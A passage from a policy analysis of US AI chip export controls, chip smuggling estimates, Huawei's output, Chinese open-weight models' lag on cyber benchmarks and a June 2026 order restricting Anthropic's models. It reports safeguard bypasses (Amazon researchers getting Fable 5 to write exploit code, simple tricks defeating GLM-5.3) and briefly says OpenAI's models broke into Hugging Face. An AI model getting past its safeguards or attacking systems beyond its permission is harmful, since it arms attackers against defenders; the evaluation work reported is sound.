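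Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the compute inside China. This is consistent with the higher share in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), which puts smuggled and rented chips together at almost half. On ChinaTalk's numbers, the combined share would be slightly over half.

The rented part is the least certain, with estimates from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. A colleague separately estimated the total from how much compute China's models would need, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

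It is also unclear what rented chips are good for. ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in sending data to and from China makes them unsuitable for large training runs. One reader objected that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The example of the engineers with the hard drives supports the reader's view, because once the data is in Malaysia, the training happens there and the distance to China hardly matters.

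This part of China's compute was also growing fast. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* forecast that rented compute would rise from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the November rule works, it could therefore take away more compute than all smuggling to date has supplied.

H100-equivalents are a crude unit because they compare only peak arithmetic speed. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s, even though H20s are excellent for running models. The unit also overstates the usable performance of Huawei's chips, since their software is worse and more of their capacity sits idle.

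### Estimating the smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper estimates the total separately from chips that went missing outside China and from chips on sale inside it.

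The diversion estimate starts with a list of public allegations. The largest is the Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second largest involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with Chinese ties. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for were mostly newer models, so they count as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Ten smaller cases bring the total to 282,000 H100-equivalents.

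Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI adjusts for this case by case, assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China but that the number for Megaspeed could be zero. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20 per cent.

Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it multiplies the discounted total by about four. This gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends more on the assumed detection rate than on anything else. Epoch AI gives the range for that rate as 10 to 80 per cent in one place and 10 to 60 in another, so the multiplier could be as high as ten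 or lower than two.

The resale estimate starts from the Chinese grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 in another. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It widens the range of sellers for 2025 and allows for much bigger sellers during the months of the H20 ban, because the *Financial Times* had found a single dealer with sales of almost $400 million. Epoch AI multiplies sellers by volume to get the size of the market, then adds the chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer, which it thinks are about 18 per cent of the total. The median estimate is 700,000, and the range goes up to 2.3 million.

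To combine the two, a computer draws a random value from each range many thousands of times and averages each pair, giving somewhat more weight to diversion. The result is 660,000, which is nearer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite that weighting, because both ranges have a long upper tail. Very large draws raise the average, and no equally extreme low draws offset them.

Averaging also makes the final interval narrower than either of the two it came from, even though the two estimates aren't independent. Both rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, and some Super Micro servers probably appear in both. If both estimates miss the same kinds of smuggling, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

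Published figures differ even for the best-documented case. Epoch AI interprets the Super Micro indictment to mean that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, gives $150 million for the same two months.

Earlier estimates were lower, though compatible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, uses an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. It raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro case became public. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is not much higher than ChinaTalk's, but it assumes that smugglers had switched to newer models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

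SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

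Including its share of the server's power, an H100 needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. A B200 needs roughly two kilowatts, so the same capacity would power only 750,000, but these would be equivalent to almost 1.9 million H100s. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore somewhere between the upper half of Epoch AI's interval and slightly above it.

Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Trade statistics suggest that many AI servers reached China through other countries in between. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times as much server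 trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The category includes ordinary servers, but servers shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which only AI servers reach.

They put the suspicious trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. If all of that went to eight-chip B200-class servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median gives 1.2 million H100-equivalents, well within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. This calculation is rough, and outsiders can't check the rest of SemiAnalysis's figure because the firm sells the data behind it. But smuggling seems to have grown in 2026, even though BIS had loosened the rules on paper.

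### What Huawei can make

Smuggling and renting chips matter largely because China cannot yet make enough good chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 and 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, and expects 2 per cent in 2027 on assumptions it considers generous to Huawei.

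The main bottleneck is memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI thinks half will use a slower type of memory and another third will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The controls on manufacturing have also limited the performance of Huawei's processors. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, delivers about three quarters of an H100's performance on 8-bit arithmetic, while the newer Ascend 950 delivers only about half. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, although US rules barred it from supplying Huawei. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950, and it probably chose a smaller processor because too many large ones made by SMIC would be defective.

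Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system will join 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This helps with some kinds of work, but chips at opposite ends of the system communicate much more slowly than neighbouring ones. Huawei's software is another weakness. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent.

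Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Longer-term forecasts depend heavily on how fast Chinese firms learn to make memory. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but several times all the compute China has now, and enough for many purposes that don't require parity with the United States.

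Satellite pictures of one data centre give an independent check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They left out one zone with too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other four buildings could support 286 megawatts. Water vapour and moving fans showed that some were running.

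To estimate the site's computing power from its electricity supply, they used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips the company would have had available when each building opened. They conclude that the three buildings in operation hold about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search may have missed some, and Chinese companies could also train one model across several sites. But China has plentiful electricity and open land, so it would presumably build something closer to Colossus 2 if it had the chips.

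### How much of the gap comes from the controls

China's small share could have causes other than the controls. Chinese companies have less money than American ones, so they might have bought fewer chips anyway. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan listed access to capital as a separate reason for the gap, alongside export controls and weaker Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

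In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other destinations under the new rules had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue. If China had kept anything like that share as sales boomed, it would now own, at a rough guess, several times as much compute as it legally does. Its share might have fallen even without the controls, because American spending on AI rose so quickly. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese buyers also often pay smugglers well above the normal price, which suggests that others were short of chips too.

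The future effect of the controls depends heavily on which sales Washington allows. IFP, a think tank that favours strict controls, modelled how much compute each country would add in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If Washington approved sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer chips, the United States would add less than four times as much. The 31-fold figure is unrealistic, given how much smuggling there has been. Still, the decision on the B30A could matter more than years of work against smuggling.

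Opponents of the controls reply that China is replacing American chips with its own. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of the home market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. These gains are real, but a company's market share can rise because its competitor has left. Both governments have kept Nvidia's better chips out of China, so Huawei can win most of a market that is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

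The more serious version of this argument is that the controls help Huawei learn to make better chips. Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work. They find faults, which Huawei then fixes in its software and its next design. Nvidia built much of its lead by working with demanding customers in this way. Epoch AI thinks this process has begun in China but is at an early stage, and that labs still choose Nvidia when they can. China also wanted self-reliance before any of these rules, as Gregory Allen points out. The controls have probably sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips somewhat. But by Epoch AI's estimates their larger effect, at least until 2030, is to hold back the results of that effort, because Huawei lost access to the factories, machines and memory it would otherwise have used.

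### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese labs have also found ways to use less compute. According to Chan, they rely on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the model for each word, and DeepSeek has developed a way to select which earlier parts of a text a model uses with less compute. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule.

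This is partly a success for Chinese engineers and partly a failure of the October 2022 limits. Compute still matters, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods and an American lab can apply them on far more chips. More efficient training therefore does little to close a gap at the frontier, though it adds to the fall in costs that Toner describes. Chinese models remain months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in compute would suggest.

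A chip shortage can limit how widely a lab deploys its models as well as how good they are. A lab needs compute to serve customers and run experiments as well as for the final training run. If it puts most of its chips into training, its models may look competitive in tests, but it can offer them to fewer people or run fewer copies as agents. The H20 helped with serving customers and running agents, so the US decision to allow its export until April 2025 relieved a shortage that tests of model quality would not have revealed.

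### Lost sales and retaliation

The controls cost American companies money, though less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when it could no longer sell the H20, which it had made for China and which had few other buyers. It still had $44 billion in revenue that quarter. For most of its other chips, demand elsewhere exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell the ones barred from China to other customers. That could change if the AI boom slows.

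*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that when the United States put export controls on Chinese companies, their American suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits, bank borrowing and employment fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The study covers many technologies besides AI chips, and a fall in market value reflects the losses investors expect rather than lost revenue. But it shows that the costs reach well beyond Nvidia, to firms that had no AI boom to make up for them.

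China has also retaliated. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced the memory controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips, radar and ammunition. In October 2025 it announced sweeping licensing requirements for rare earth exports, shortly after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November the two governments suspended both of these measures for a year.

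It isn't always clear what China was retaliating against. Its earlier rare earth controls, in April 2025, were a response to tariffs. But in the late 2025 exchange, Washington had to give up a control, at least temporarily, to get materials that its own manufacturers needed. Thomas Schelling wanted governments to count this sort of burden, because a shortage of these materials can also weaken the armed forces of the country that imposed the controls.

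### From chips to military power

The official purpose of the rules is to limit what AI can do for China's armed forces and intelligence services, but there is much less evidence that they achieve this. In the November rule, BIS explains its concern that large amounts of compute can help train models for developing weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but it doesn't identify a Chinese weapon or intelligence operation that the controls have delayed.

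Public evidence suggests that the Chinese army often buys AI chips in small quantities. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified only 97 AI chips in public Chinese military purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. In January 2024 Reuters found that military bodies and state institutes had kept buying restricted Nvidia chips in small batches. One army unit in the city of Wuxi asked for three A100s and later for a single H100. Secret programmes don't publish their orders, so these records may be unrepresentative. But if the US government can't stop hundreds of thousands of chips from reaching China, it is unlikely to stop orders this small.

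The controls could still weaken the Chinese military indirectly, because Chinese labs with fewer chips may build weaker models for the army to adopt. But the army can get chips ahead of companies. On ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders. A military project that needed 10,000 of them would take less than 1 per cent, and the shortage would fall on companies and their customers. The controls are more likely to affect military uses that need a large share of the national total, such as training a frontier model or running a huge number of agents to search for software flaws or sift through intercepted messages.

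Chinese intelligence agencies can also do without chips in China, as the hackers who used Anthropic's own model in September 2025 did.

Better evidence of the controls' effect on China's military would be, for example, a documented case of engineers scaling back a military project because they couldn't get enough chips, or an assessment like the one the CIA made of the Soviet chip industry in 1986. American intelligence agencies may have such evidence. The estimates from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis cover how many chips reach China or its companies, but not how many of those go to the armed forces.

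## Chinese open-weight models and the time defenders have

If chip controls make anyone safer from hackers, they do so by delaying when Chinese labs can build models that are good at hacking. The delay matters far beyond China, because these labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download and run. British and American government institutes have tested several of these open-weight models on cyberattacks, so there are fairly good estimates of how far behind they are. It is much harder to estimate how much of the delay comes from the controls.

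### Measuring a capability lag

A capability lag is the time by which one group of models trails another on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the date a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The lag therefore looks shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

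The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so its chance is 50 per cent when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

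On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

Other tests give very different lags for V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own choice of tests makes it look two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a similar figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got longer lags in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

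| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

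*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long open-weight models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, partly because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. The analysis speculates that the lag is longer still for real work, because developers train models on the kinds of task that appear in tests.

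Tests could instead overstate the lag, because people who want to keep their tests secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve slightly degraded versions. But CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud chips, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found an eight-month lag.

All these figures describe the past. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

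### What the cyber tests found

AISI's July study tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, while those released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

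AISI puts less weight on the network test because it has few such networks and can't always tell why a model gets stuck. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The results put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models:

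| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that can run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had managed six and seven. A criminal can keep trying, though in a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms. The simulation had no defenders, did not penalise noisy behaviour, contained a deliberate way through and gave the model an initial foothold in the network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 doesn't mean doing half the work.

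The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to see the most they could do, so ordinary customers can't get the same performance. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. For a criminal choosing a tool in July 2026, the practical difference between the models was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

In August, about a month after Kimi K3 failed to build a complete exploit, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which made that failure less reassuring. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported a score of 54 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 57 in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If Z.ai and CAISI ran the test in comparable ways, GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind on this measure.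 It matched Mythos 5 at detecting flaws, but in a six-hour test of building attacks it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the more cautious estimate, using Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Both accounts can be right, because a model can acquire a dangerous skill before it matches the first model that had it.

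The latest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three simulated networks with better security than those in earlier tests. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. AISI thinks this gap has broadly held since July. Attackers' tools still improve when the gap is steady, because both the leading models and the open-weight models behind them are getting better.

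The lag in general capability is somewhat shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months between January and late May 2026, and Raschka's figure for 3 December is about three months. It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up in the long run. The Artificial Analysis index shows the gap narrowing from almost ten months in December 2024, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks shows it growing since January 2025.

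### The falling cost of a fixed capability

AISI also compared the cost of pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is five months newer, cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. The difference between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12, was much smaller.

These are list prices, which depend on profit margins as well as running costs. V4 Pro's price advantage also looks smaller next to a small American model. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test. Prices for a given ability are falling in both countries.

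The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability is shrinking too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less. That is faster than the couple of years in Toner's example. If the same lag holds for hacking, attacks that required a data centre when Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 could be run on a gaming computer in 2027, and controls on large chip shipments would not affect that.

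### How Chinese labs keep up

American labs have several times as much compute as Chinese labs, yet they lead by only a few months. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. That conclusion may be too strong, because it relied on published benchmarks, which make Chinese models look better than they are. But the controls clearly leave Chinese labs with several ways to catch up.

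One way to make progress with fewer chips is to find better methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through more efficient algorithms and not only through more computing power. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". In post-training, a model that has already learned from a huge mass of text practises particular kinds of task. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months this way. It did not have to repeat the initial training, but post-training also takes computing power, so a chip shortage can still slow it down.

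Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find efficiencies that American labs did not need to look for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's success reinforces the case for export controls* replies that DeepSeek was "a single data point", and that the controls limit how much China can train in total, not whether one project succeeds. DeepSeek is no longer the only example, since Z.ai and Moonshot have also built leading open-weight models. The point about total training is still reasonable, but a single successful project is enough to give attackers a hacking tool if the lab publishes the weights.

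Another way is the distillation that Anthropic complains about. A lab collects a better model's answers to many questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the good ones. This saves much of the trial and error in teaching a skill, and the lab needs only accounts with the American company, which chip controls don't restrict.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so there would be few such answers to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models protect against misuse by customers and also keep dangerous skills out of models trained on their outputs.

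Later evidence doesn't fit this explanation very well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro then made large gains on cyber tests. Filters may have slowed Moonshot for a while, but other labs evidently have ways to teach hacking without Anthropic's answers. One way is to let a model practise on real flaws and check automatically whether its exploits work.

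Chinese labs could also rent compute when they trained all these models. The November 2026 rule against renting it came after Kimi K3.1 Pro, so none of the measured lags reflect that rule. Kratsios further alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, Kimi K3 partly reflects poor enforcement.

Published research is the easiest way for a lab to catch up. US export rules generally don't apply to published work, and a lab can read a competitor's paper or study its open weights without asking permission. Chinese labs also learn from each other this way. Once DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model with a technical report, Z.ai doesn't have to rediscover what they did.

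### What the controls can take credit for

Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chips. The controls could have set Chinese labs back by more than the few months they now trail, since with unlimited chips they might have been ahead by now. Or they might still trail by about the same amount, because they started later, have less money or rely on copying existing models.

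Raschka's figures suggest that a lack of chips doesn't explain the whole Chinese lag. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips and faces no export controls, so plenty of compute evidently doesn't guarantee a good open-weight model. The comparison is imperfect, because the strongest American labs keep their best models closed and Amazon may not have made Ergo a priority.

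Changes in the lag over time also don't establish whether the controls are its main cause. Washington tightened them in October 2023 and again in 2024 and 2025. If they were the main cause, the lag should have grown as Chinese labs used up their stockpiles and American data centres expanded. The 17-benchmark analysis shows such growth since early 2025, but AISI found that the lag on cyber shrank over roughly the same period. Smuggling and renting were also growing during this time.

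The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs somewhat. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and DeepSeek's founder has complained about this. There is also some evidence that Chinese labs have had trouble serving customers. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably for lack of compute, although it also mentions reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle. This evidence is not enough to estimate the delay in months.

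The November rule may be a better test. If it works, labs that depended on rented chips should fall further behind during 2027, and by more than labs with plenty of their own. If the lag stays at four to seven months even though rented compute has become scarce, the case that chips determine the lag will look much weaker.

### From one lab's progress to everyone's access

A Chinese lab that kept its weights private could still help the Chinese state, but criminals elsewhere would have to get past its account checks and monitoring. Publishing the weights removes both barriers. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. People with the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals.

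The safeguards on the Chinese open-weight GLM models are often easy to bypass. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to build exploits when this was presented as an ordinary technical task. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the method, using simple tricks that failed against Anthropic's protected models.

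Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many to run on a home computer. A user has to rent powerful servers or pay a hosting company, which might notice suspicious activity. This is a small obstacle for a ransomware gang, and it shrinks each year as compact models catch up with larger ones.

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as risky. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But some of its protections, such as screening users' requests, work only while Z.ai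 itself runs the model.

### Whether to restrict open-weight models

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with top cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing the joint test of Kimi K3. But that test is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which is much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

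Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help repel them, according to The Decoder. Organisations can run such models on their own machines without sending sensitive code to a supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski see them as a hedge for countries that could suddenly lose access to American models, but warn that governments may restrict open weights too.

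Supporters of open weights care about much more than security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a tool that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. Many such uses need only small models, so a limit on the most capable models could leave these uses unaffected. It would be harder to spare businesses, researchers and security teams that want a model close to the frontier.

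Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on publishing weights in the United States would have given defenders little extra time, because attackers would have used the best Chinese open-weight model, which is about three months ahead of the best American one. The government could also bar American companies from hosting Chinese models, but this would mostly affect law-abiding users, and copies would stay available elsewhere.

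Chinese labs and their government therefore have more control over this part of the buffer than the US government does. If Moonshot and Z.ai waited six months before publishing the weights of their most cyber-capable models, and other labs did the same, the time before anyone could download such models would roughly double. No one has shown that the chip controls cause a delay that long.

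## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

The US government can stop an American company from offering a closed model, though it can't recall weights that a Chinese lab has published. It did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026, in the first American export control on access to a running model. The order cut off allied defenders along with possible attackers.

### The order and its withdrawal

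Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for defenders. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

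Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

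The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. It exempted citizens and permanent residents wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstate its effect when they argue, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, that such a rule locks out most engineers at American labs. They base this on the share of technical staff at the leading labs who were born abroad, which is as high as 70 per cent.

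On 26 June, a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could approve its users one by one. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

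### Whether using a model counts as an export

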